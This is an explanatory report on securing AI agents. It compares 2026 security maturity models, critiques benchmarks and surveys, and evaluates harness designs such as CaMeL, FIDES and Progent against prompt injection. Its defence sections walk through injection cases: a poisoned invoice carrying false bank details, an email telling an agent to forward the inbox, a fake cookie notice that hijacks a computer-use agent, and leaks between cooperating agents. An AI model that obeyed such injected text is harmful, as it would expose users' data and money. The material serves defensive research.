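A maturity model describes a series of levels for some kind of work, from improvised at the bottom to routine, measured and regularly improved at the top. Many follow the Capability Maturity Model, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) created for software development. For each practice, such as giving each agent its own credentials, an assessor finds the highest level whose requirements the organisation meets. Together, the results form a profile or an overall score.

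A maturity level measures how dependably an organisation carries out a practice, which differs from how well the practice works. A firm in which one careful engineer checks every agent's permissions may be safe today, but it gets a low level because the checks would stop if she left. A firm with a written procedure, trained staff and a quarterly review gets a high level, even if the procedure allows agents to do too much.

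### Four models from 2026

Four maturity models appeared within four weeks in May and June 2026. The first was Cochran's *SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (2026), written for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The second was the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026). OWASP included its model in a longer report, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, and the consulting company Accenture (2026) published the last with the SEI.

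| Model | What it assesses | Parts | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | An organisation's AI security, including its use of AI for defence | 3 pillars | 5 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A company's security programme for the AI it uses | 12 categories | 5 |
| OWASP | Whether oversight is adequate for each agent | Type of agent against level of governance | 4 or 5, depending on the account |
| Accenture and the SEI | Readiness to adopt AI and profit from it | 8 dimensions | 5 |

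SANS has the most explicit arithmetic. Its three pillars are Protect (securing AI against attack), Utilize (using AI to detect and respond to threats) and Govern (policy and oversight). Assessors score every question from 0 to 5 according to the evidence, and the default weights are 35% each for Protect and Govern and 30% for Utilize. Suppose a company scores 4 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. Its weighted score is

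0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.6

Two rules then cap the overall stage at one above the Govern score and one above the lowest pillar's score, so this company ends at Stage 3. The first rule seems redundant, because Govern can never score below the lowest pillar, which makes the second rule always at least as strict.

The caps can also lower the stage of a company whose security team doesn't use AI. A company with 5 for Protect, 5 for Govern and 1 for Utilize has a weighted score of 3.8, but the cap puts it at Stage 2, even though its agents might be very hard to misuse. SANS suggests Stage 3 or above for most organisations that handle regulated data or offer AI to customers. This company would fall short because its security team doesn't use AI, which has little to do with whether its agents can be hijacked. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves out how a security team uses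 AI, which makes its levels easier to interpret.

The Alliance gives each of its twelve categories between one and three indicators per level, starting at Level 2, because Level 1 means no AI-specific practice exists. It chose indicators that distinguish one level from the next, and says that meeting one suggests a company is probably near that level. This inference works as long as the company meets the indicator because its security practice is good in general. If managers introduce the few scored items to raise the score, meeting them is no longer evidence about the rest of the company's practice.

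The Alliance also advises most companies against aiming for Level 5 in most categories, since the last step is expensive and often reduces risk only a little. Mogull (2026) writes in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that the general structure received more than 600 comments in public review, but that the Alliance released the indicators before they had gone through public review.

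OWASP's model combines the type of AI agent with the level of governance, rather than using a single scale. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), a company first classifies each agent, from tools that employees adopt without approval to agents the company built itself, and then checks whether its governance is good enough for that type. If it isn't, the company can improve its controls or reduce what the agent may do. Infosecurity Magazine lists six types of agent and four levels of governance. The security vendor Cycode lists nine types and five levels, which makes 45 combinations, and says that OWASP marks a few combinations below governance level 3 as "do not deploy".

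This is the most useful of the four for deciding about a particular agent. Governance adequate for an assistant inside an office suite may be far too weak for an agent that runs code, and a single score for the whole company would not show the difference. This approach requires a complete list of the company's agents, which OWASP expects to take several quarters to compile, according to Cycode.

The model from Accenture and the SEI has the broadest research behind it. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations* describes interviews with more than two dozen executives, a survey of nearly 600 practitioners and pilots at several Fortune 500 companies. But the model's five levels, from "exploratory" to "future-ready", describe how well an organisation adopts AI. One of its eight dimensions is "risk and governance",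 but none is security. A company could therefore rank as "future-ready" mainly because its AI projects make money.

Most of the publishers have something to sell to a company with a low score. SANS's results page leads to its training, the Alliance built its model into an enterprise membership programme, and Accenture sells advice on adopting AI. OWASP is a non-profit, though the researcher who presented its model works for Pillar Security, an AI security company. These interests don't make the levels wrong, but all these organisations would lose business if typical customers learned they were already mature enough.

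### Agents' credentials, stage by stage

Control of agents' credentials is a good practice to score because many of the 2026 incidents involved stolen keys. From Stage 3, SANS requires an organisation to manage the identities of its agents and other programs, and to document a human owner for every deployed agent. The rest of the table is an illustration that fits the practice to SANS's stage names, and the wording is not SANS's own.

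| Stage | How the company handles agents' credentials | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaware / ad hoc | Employees paste their own keys into agents, and nobody keeps a list | Nothing to check |
| 2. Reactive / policy-emerging | A policy forbids shared keys, and someone keeps a list of agents by hand | The policy and the list |
| 3. Defined / risk-informed | Every agent has its own identity and a named owner | The list, against the agents found running |
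| 4. Managed / integrated | Keys expire quickly, cover only the agent's task and stop working when the owner leaves | Logs of expired keys, and an attempt to use an old one |
| 5. Optimizing / adaptive | The company withdraws keys automatically after unusual behaviour and tightens permissions after each exercise | Results of the exercises and the changes that followed |

Suppose a company lists 40 agents, and its security manager says that they all use short-lived keys, which would put the company at Stage 4. If she has no documents to support this, SANS's rule caps her answer at 2. If she produces the policy and a copy of the settings, the answer of 4 will probably stand.

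An assessor who searches the company's systems finds 46 agents. Two of the extra six are using a former employee's key, which still works. Since Stage 3 requires an owner for every agent, the company is really at Stage 2. The cap on undocumented answers would have produced the right score by luck, but it would also have given a 2 to a company that had done all the work and documented none of it.

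Documents can therefore mislead even when everyone is honest. Aqua Security's replacement of its credentials was incomplete, but a record of it would have looked like good evidence of a mature process. METR's researcher had reason to think that his server required a login. Somebody would have had to try Aqua's old credentials, or try to use the researcher's server without logging in, to discover these problems.

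Quick self-assessments are weaker still. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026) has 15 questions and takes about ten minutes. Its instructions are to score no higher than 2 without a document, policy or metric to point to, but users must apply this limit themselves. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a company leaves a claim blank unless a named person can produce the proof within one business day. Cycode also recommends searching for agents before scoring anything, because a company can't assess credentials it doesn't know exist. Cycode sells software for this search, but the advice is sound whichever tool a company uses.

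### "No Security Meter for AI"

People who distrust test scores make the strongest case for assessing process. In May 2026, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* argued that no benchmark can show a company whether its AI is secure. Software security specialist Gary McGraw co-founded the institute.

The institute first criticizes benchmarks in general. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of the next model, which then scores well without having become more capable. Benchmarks also tend to measure only narrow performance, and sometimes they fail to measure even that. The institute cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that it was possible to get almost perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for agents without completing a single task.

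Security is harder to measure than capability because it depends on the whole system. Safeguards made a difference to the security of Anthropic's browser agent, which shows that a score for the model alone is not enough. Skill at security work doesn't help much either, since a model that is very good at finding flaws in other people's code may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

The institute compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when specialists concentrated on attacking finished programs. Software companies later moved towards assessing how programs are made. McGraw (2026), in *No Security Meter for AI*, the abstract of a talk on the paper, says a similar move will "probably" work for AI. Until then, he recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up the "WHAT piles", his name for the data models learn from. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called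 the paper a good report.

Other research supports the complaint about benchmarks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks their designers defined in advance, for example with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Security benchmarks that use a fixed set of injections have the same weakness, since adaptive attacks defeat published defences more often than static ones do.

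Attack tests do give buyers useful information, and the institute goes too far if it means that they give none. Gemini 4 Argon resisted an attacker in most scenarios and Kimi K3 resisted the same attacker in almost none, a difference large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. A test can show that a product is easy to hijack but not that it is safe, and much of the trouble comes from providers and readers who treat test results as proof of safety.

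Process scores have the same defect. The Cloud Security Alliance says its model does not show whether a particular AI project is secure. As with certificates, an organisation can do everything the assessor asks and still connect an agent that forwards confidential mail. Anthropic handled Elad Meged's reports as an organisation with a mature process would, but he still got past the next patch.

It is also unclear how much a higher level reduces losses. SANS says it validated its model through field assessments with practitioners, and Accenture and the SEI ran pilots. Those exercises can show that a model is usable and that people recognise their own organisation in it. To show that the levels predict how secure a company is, someone would have to score a group of companies and compare their breaches over the following year, or have the same team attack the same agent as each company had configured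 it.

Process is probably the better guide to what happens after the purchase. An attack test can go out of date with the next update, whereas a company that keeps an accurate list of its agents can at least find the affected ones and cut their access. But an adaptive attack on the actual configuration is much better evidence for deciding whether to connect a mailbox now. McGraw also has a stake in the argument, since he co-wrote the original Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), the process standard that the paper holds up as an example.

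### What BSIMM observed in 111 firms

Unlike the other models, BSIMM describes what companies do and doesn't prescribe what they should do. An activity enters the model only if several organisations already carry it out. Assessors interview staff, gather evidence and compare each company with its peers. The sixteenth edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 128 activities at 111 organisations, which together have about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications.

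IT Security Guru (2026) reports a 12% increase in organisations that rank risks to decide where they can safely use code written by a language model. It also reports 10% increases in the use of custom rules in automated code review to catch flaws typical of such code, and in the use of attack intelligence to follow new AI threats.

These changes are small, and the announcements don't give the base for the percentages. If 30 firms had ranked the risks of AI-written code before, a 12% increase would mean about four more firms. An increase of 12 percentage points would mean about 13 more of the 111 firms. Some of the difference between editions may also come from firms joining or leaving the study.

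According to Black Duck, leading organisations mostly applied their existing controls, such as design reviews and risk assessments, to AI. This is encouraging for AI-written code, which can contain the same flaws as any other code, but less so for prompt injection, because a conventional code review can pass a harness whose model will follow instructions in an untrusted document.

Black Duck draws stronger conclusions than BSIMM's counts support. According to Black Duck, BSIMM makes clear that AI-written code is not secure by default. This may well be true, and Veracode's tests also suggest this, but BSIMM counts security activities, not flaws in code. Black Duck also reports that 29% more firms offered developers security advice through open collaboration channels, and attributes the change in training largely to AI. The study can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as remote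 work. Black Duck sells tools for finding flaws in software, so it benefits if firms conclude that AI has made their old methods inadequate.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys reach far more organisations than assessors can visit, but most record opinions and memories. IT Brew reports on a Cloud Security Alliance survey that people often cite as proof of how insecure agents are. Cycode describes its own survey and one from New Relic, which sells software for monitoring applications. The 2025 edition of IBM's annual study of the cost of data breaches included questions about AI.

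| Survey | Sample | Finding | What the sponsor or publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Enterprises; IT Brew gives no number | 65% had at least one agent-related incident | Memberships and training; IT Brew names no sponsor |
| Cycode, 2026 | 400 organisations | All had AI-written code, and 19% claimed complete visibility of where they used AI | Software that finds AI tools and AI-written code |
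| New Relic, 2026 | Technology decision-makers; Cycode gives no number | 82% had a production failure tied to AI-written code within six months | Software that detects production failures |
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had a data breach | 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application | Security and AI governance software |

The 65% figure requires the most caution. IT Brew says the incidents resulted in "data exposure, operational disruption, and financial losses", which could mean that every incident caused all three or that each caused at least one. It doesn't give the survey question, so readers can't tell whether a respondent would have counted a brief outage or an email sent to the wrong colleague. IT Brew cites the figure directly after describing the deletion of PocketOS's database, which involved no attacker. SANS separates security incidents, such as prompt injection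 and data theft, from reliability incidents, such as false answers, and assigns them to different departments. A survey that asked about the two types separately would be much more useful.

A count of companies with "at least one" incident also depends on how many agents each company runs. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of an incident in a year, a company with 105 agents has a 65% chance of at least one, while a company with five has about a 5% chance. The same survey result could therefore come from companies with many fairly reliable agents or from companies with a few very unreliable ones. Some respondents must also have had incidents they never noticed, which would make the true figure higher.

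IBM's 13% doesn't apply to companies in general, because the Ponemon Institute, which conducts the research, interviews organisations that have already had a breach. The 13% comes to about 78 organisations. IBM also reported that 97% of them lacked proper access controls for AI, which became the headline in many articles. But without the same figure for organisations whose AI wasn't breached, there is no way to tell whether the missing controls caused the breaches. If nearly every company lacked such controls at the time, a figure near 97% would be expected even if the controls made no difference. The breaches took place between March 2024 and February 2025, before most companies had AI agents with access to much.

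Respondents often overrate what they know. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that employees were using unapproved AI tools, so at least 49% said both. A company can have good monitoring and still suspect that something escapes it, but the overlap suggests that many respondents used "visibility" rather loosely. In New Relic's survey, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review. The 82% with a production failure is hard to interpret, because most companies have production failures from human code too and Cycode gives no figure for those.

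An older Alliance report, Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), shows how a seller can frame a result. It presents findings on maturity beside the claim that Gemini had reached 48% adoption. Organisations with formal governance were twice as likely to adopt agents, which Google Cloud calls a "maturity multiplier". Governance may have made them confident enough to adopt agents, but large companies with big budgets are also more likely to have both formal governance and agents.

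In the same report, 52% of respondents named exposure of sensitive data as their main risk, far more than named prompt injection. Respondents had to choose between the two, although injection is one way that data gets exposed. A company that took the ranking literally might spend its budget on stopping employees from pasting secrets into chatbots and leave the mailbox agent open to injection.

### RAND's levels for the providers

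*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known security scale for providers. Its five levels cover the protection of a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, rather than the security of the whole product. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its provider's safeguards.

RAND defines each level by the attacker that the provider could probably stop.

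| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional working alone | A few weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency's standard operation | A hundred experts, a year and up to $10 million |
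| SL5 | A top state agency's highest priority | A thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion |

This scale is better than those of the maturity models because it commits the provider to an outcome. If a company claims SL3 and a small criminal gang then steals its weights, the claim was wrong, regardless of the company's paperwork. Assigning a level still requires judgement, since nobody can hire a thousand experts to test a claim of SL5. Nevo and colleagues therefore list the protections they think each level requires, and an assessor would in practice mostly check those. Nevo and colleagues expected SL5 to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies.

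A theft of weights would also affect ordinary customers. Nasr and colleagues used access to a model's internals in some of their attacks on defences, and a thief would have the same access to a stolen commercial model. The thief could also try millions of injections on the copy without the provider noticing, then send customers only the ones that worked.

There is little public information about how secure the laboratories are, and most of it comes from the laboratories themselves. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities, up to SL4 for some that could speed up AI research, but these recommendations don't show what Google has achieved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. Anthropic's claim excluded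 sophisticated insiders, so it falls somewhat short of SL3 as RAND describes it.

Outsiders have mostly had to guess which security level a provider has reached. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts a fictional leading laboratory that is still working towards SL3 in early 2026 and has hardly begun to protect itself against states. The group follows the laboratories closely, but its scenario is a forecast, not an audit. An audit would need access to the provider's networks, staff and buildings, and permission to publish the level even if it was low.

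## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

No attack test or maturity level can guarantee that an agent won't be hijacked, so designers can assume that it will be and build the harness so that a hijacked model can do little harm. The model may still treat a stranger's text as an instruction, but the harness blocks the resulting action.

The idea is much older than language models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the new designs with the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is software that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. Attackers must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. A large language model is far too large to verify, so the check has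 to sit outside the model.

### CaMeL: a plan made before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. The first, the planner, receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and an interpreter (ordinary software that runs the program line by line) makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an email or a web page, the interpreter gives that text to the second model, which is quarantined and can't call tools. The quarantined model returns a value, such as an amount or a summary. The interpreter stores the value under a name, which the program can use without the planner ever reading the value.

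An attacker who controls the email therefore can't add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the attacker might still change the data that a legitimate step uses, such as the address in a call to send mail. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies a policy that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its inputs and the records for those inputs.

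### One invoice, from request to email

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the latest invoice from a supplier and email the summary to her manager, Dana. In a CaMeL-style design, the task would run like this:

1. The planner reads the request and writes the program: fetch the invoice, get a summary of it, look up Dana's address in the company directory, and send the summary there.
2. The interpreter fetches the invoice and records that it came from an outsider.
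3. The quarantined model reads the invoice, hidden text included, and returns a summary. The summary inherits the invoice's records.
4. The policy checks the email. Dana's address came from the directory, which outsiders can't edit, and the company lets managers read invoices, so the policy allows the call.
5. The interpreter sends the email.

An attacker who wrote the invoice could attempt several things:

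| Attacker's aim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for passwords | Blocked | The program has no such step |
| Send the summary to an outside address | Blocked | The address comes from the directory |
| Copy another email into the summary | Blocked | The quarantined model sees only the invoice |
| Give false bank details | Gets through | The user asked for a summary of what the invoice contains |
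| Add a link to a fake payment page | Gets through unless a rule removes links | The policy accepts an outsider's text in the body |
| Make the summary leave out the due date | Gets through | Nothing checks the summary for accuracy |

If Dana pays, the false bank details could cost the company more than a leaked email would. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded from its scope attacks whose only effect is misleading text. Companies already guard against invoice fraud by comparing the bank details on an invoice with those on file, and the same check works here.

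The protection also depends on the request. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to the contact named on the invoice, the address would have come from the outsider, and the policy would have to block the email or require her approval. An attacker may also learn secrets from how the program runs, for example from whether an error stops it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

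The separation can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants text in a database. The agent that queries the database and the agent that coordinates the work both treat the text as untrusted. But when the text reaches a third agent, which handles email, that agent's planner reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker. Dana's assistant could make a similar mistake if it trusted every email from a colleague.

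### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, uses similar labels but lets the planner work one step at a time. The planner can read a trusted result before choosing the next action, while the harness replaces untrusted results with placeholder names. The planner can also retrieve a hidden value, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted from that point on, and the harness blocks any consequential call, such as a payment.

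When an agent combines documents, their secrecy labels allow the result to go only to people who may read all of them. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read the invoice, and Ben, Cleo and Dana may read the contract behind it, only Ben and Cleo may receive a summary of both. The harness determines this from the labels, without having to interpret either document.

In the invoice task, FIDES would send the same email as CaMeL, including the false bank details. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the text in the body of the email to be trusted, but that would block every summary of an outsider's document.

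These designs depend on someone labelling data correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues call this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. If a user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the system treats it as her own words. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, which seems the wrong default for a security product.

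### Progent: rules for each tool call

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild their agent, but Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is Dana. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. At first, Progent's rules allow the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A separate language model then proposes rules that let the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. Once the agent has found the name, the rules let it post messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward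 the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent still posts the summary.

The weak point is the model that writes the rules, because it reads the same untrusted text and an attacker can try to fool it. Progent uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to check whether a proposed change would allow any call that the old rules forbade. If so, the change needs approval, but Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions. An attacker can't widen the agent's permissions without approval, but a careless approver can still let a harmful change through.

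Progent checks the inputs to a call but doesn't track where they came from. In the invoice task, a rule that allows emails to Dana would let one through even if the agent had copied another confidential message into the body. Dana would then see something she shouldn't, though the attacker wouldn't receive it.

### Sandboxes and narrow credentials

A sandbox works at a lower level. The operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to files and network addresses outside a fixed list, whichever program makes the request. This suits coding agents, which run commands that nobody can list in advance. Rules on tool calls may do little for such agents. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the ideas of CaMeL and Progent to command-line agents and tested them with five models. In nine of ten comparisons, the results overlapped with those for agents without the controls. A single command can read, change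 and send files at once, which probably makes it hard to write a rule that is both safe and useful. The results apply only to these adaptations, and a more faithful version of CaMeL might do better.

Sandboxes have the opposite weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. The sandbox doesn't check what the message is for. Meged's last attack on Claude Code's automated job got data out in a similar way, through a website that the product allowed.

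Credentials should have their own limits, on both what they give access to and how long they work, since so many of the 2026 thefts involved keys. GitHub, for example, gives apps access tokens that expire after one hour and that developers can restrict to particular repositories. A thief who finds such a token a week later can't use it. But a short lifetime doesn't help much against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent uses the credential at once, so the protection comes mostly from restricting what the credential can access.

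A safer arrangement keeps the credential away from the agent. When Anthropic introduced a web version of Claude Code in October 2025, it put the agent in a sandbox and kept the user's GitHub credentials outside it. A separate program inspects each request to GitHub, checking, for instance, that the agent is writing to the permitted branch, and only then attaches the real token. A hijacked agent therefore can't reveal the token, but it can still damage the branch it is allowed to change.

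### Human approval and Meta's Rule of Two

Under all these designs, an agent eventually attempts an action that might be right or wrong, and most of the designs then leave the decision to a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in an AI product.

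Older research on web browsers suggests that fatigue depends on the prompt as well as the person. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in two browsers. Users clicked past about 10% of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. People do heed warnings that are rare and usually right, but an agent that asks about every file trains its user to approve requests out of habit.

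Progent's solver helps here because it lets most rule changes through without asking a person. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of rule updates would have widened the agent's permissions. They compared four settings: rules that never change, automatic refusal of every widening, automatic approval of every widening, and a person who reviews the initial rules and each widening. Human review reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and automatic refusal was the safest setting without a reviewer. However, a reviewer in an experiment has little else to do, so a busy employee would probably not match that result.

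Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is a guide to when a person has to be involved. It lists three properties:

- the agent processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, Meta says it shouldn't run without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

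The invoice agent has all three. The company could remove one by having the agent show the summary to the user, who would then send it herself. It could also accept invoices only from verified suppliers, although criminals may control a supplier's mailbox. The rule covers more than the lethal trifecta, because changing something counts even if no data leaves the company.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, a recruiter's tool can approve a doctored CV without access to private data. The rule also leads back to approval fatigue, because people would have to supervise nearly every useful agent. The AI Risk Quadrant found the lethal trifecta in 98% of the agents it scored.

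### Results against fixed attacks

The designs look excellent on AgentDojo, the usual set of simulated tasks. Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every request for wider permissions was approved automatically. On ASB, another set of simulated tasks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked there used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported no successful injections of the kinds CaMeL covers. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

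In tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none once the harness enforced its policies. However, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered exactly the places where attacks would appear, which a company labelling its own mailbox would not know in advance.

FIDES also made the agent less useful. Averaged over the benchmark's four settings, an ordinary agent running GPT-4o completed about 84% of tasks when nobody attacked it, and the agent with FIDES completed about 50%. The ordinary agent completed about 42% under the same policies with nothing hidden behind names. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovers some of the usefulness lost to the policies. A stronger model recovered more because it was better at working with values it couldn't see.

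### The few adaptive tests

Filters and specially trained models had also looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks before Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences. None of the twelve was designed to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Few researchers have since attacked such designs adaptively, and the largest test is by Ma and colleagues.

The table gives their results for Progent and CaMeL. Attack success is the share of 389 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal in which the attack worked. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack.

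| Model | Attack success: no defence / Progent / CaMeL | Tasks completed: no defence / Progent / CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% / 7.7% / 0.0% | 66.7% / 63.2% / 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% / 1.5% / 1.8% | 77.2% / 73.7% / 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% / 3.6% / 0.3% | 63.2% / 57.9% / 28.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% / 4.6% / 0.5% | 89.5% / 78.9% / 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 70.2% / 63.2% / 40.4% |

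CaMeL resisted the attacks very well. The only ones counted as successful against it were in the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues had checked their own results on those tasks by hand and found that the benchmark counted some attacks as successful when no injection had worked. The same may have happened with CaMeL.

But CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 25 to 51 percentage points, far more than the seven points its designers reported. CaMeL requires a model to write a whole program without seeing any data, which is hard, and Ma and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models, whereas the designers used o3, a large reasoning model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL stopped about five of seven otherwise successful attacks but reduced task completion by 30 percentage points. A customer might reasonably reject that trade-off unless a much stronger attacker was likely.

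Progent kept most of the agent's usefulness and let a few more attacks through. The true attack success rates could be higher, because Ma and colleagues prepared their attacks against a cheaper rule-writing model than the one they used in the final test.

Narisetty and colleagues ran the other independent test of Progent in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to act as the agent and to write the rules, and the test covered eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings.

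| Setting | Attack success: no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence / Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% / 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% |

Narisetty and colleagues tested only one adaptive attack, written by hand. It presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. It worked less often than the fixed attack. They think the agent was probably less likely to act on the gentler wording, so the low rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence.

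Progent's drawbacks were clearest in the office tasks, where it halved the number of tasks the agent completed, even though no attack had succeeded without it. It also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. If the calls cost about the same, a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost $1.50. Fewer tasks may have been completed partly because such a small model wrote the rules, since Progent was much less disruptive in the other two studies.

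Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on designs of this kind, and their study has not been peer-reviewed. They acknowledge that a stronger attack remains untested. Shi and colleagues had also attacked Progent's rule-writing model themselves, with success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. For FIDES, Narisetty and colleagues list only results from fixed attacks.

A capable attacker would probably stop trying to get forbidden actions past the check and look for ways to do harm with permitted ones. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) demonstrates this against a version of CaMeL that operates a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent must close. The attacker puts a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The model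 that reads the screen identifies it as a real notice, the program takes the branch for closing it, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

Labels don't help much in this case, because a click can log the user in or delete a file, depending on where it lands. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checks, such as using another model to confirm what is on the screen, and found ways to attack those too.

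### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the login may need a code sent by email. The instruction is genuine but comes from the page rather than the user, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't complete the purchase.

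With CaMeL, none of the four models in the main comparison completed any of these tasks. With Progent, they completed between 3% and 25%. Without a defence, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%, and the fourth completed only 10%. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that is easy to achieve when the agent never finishes its work.

The test was somewhat unfair to the stricter designs because Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, while these designs are supposed to ask for confirmation when something unexpected happens. They also used a fixed attack and mostly older models, so the results are better evidence of the designs' usefulness than of their security.

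DRIFT did better, completing 30% to 37% of the tasks with the three stronger models. Li is also its lead designer. DRIFT starts with a plan too, but lets a language model judge whether a departure from the plan fits the user's request, which again gives an attacker a model to manipulate. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, adaptive attacks at least doubled the success rate against DRIFT, for example from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

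Foerster and colleagues' results for computer use are more encouraging. Their planner wrote programs of about 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, because it had to prepare for many possible screens. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. The added security would not justify that loss of performance for most office work, but it might for a bank.

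### Limits in commercial products

Providers have mostly adopted sandboxes and approval prompts. Google has gone furthest towards the research designs. In December 2025 it described a check in Chrome's AI agent that was partly inspired by CaMeL. After the agent proposes an action, another model sees a description of the action but not the web page, and can veto it. An attacker therefore can't use the page to give the checking model instructions directly. But the planning model still reads the page, so the design lacks CaMeL's guarantee that outside text can't add steps to the agent's plan.

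The table gives the defaults that providers documented in late 2025. They change these settings often, so a customer should check the current ones.

| Product | Limit | On by default? | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex | Commands can write only in the project folder and can't use the network | Yes | The agent has to ask before it downloads a package or works elsewhere |
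| Claude Code | The agent asks before it edits files or runs most commands | Yes | Uninterrupted work |
| Claude Code's sandbox | The operating system limits the files and websites that commands can reach | No | Some setup, and tools that need wider access |
| Google's agent in Chrome | The agent can use only sites relevant to the task, and asks before purchases and messages | Yes | Shopping and messaging without interruption |

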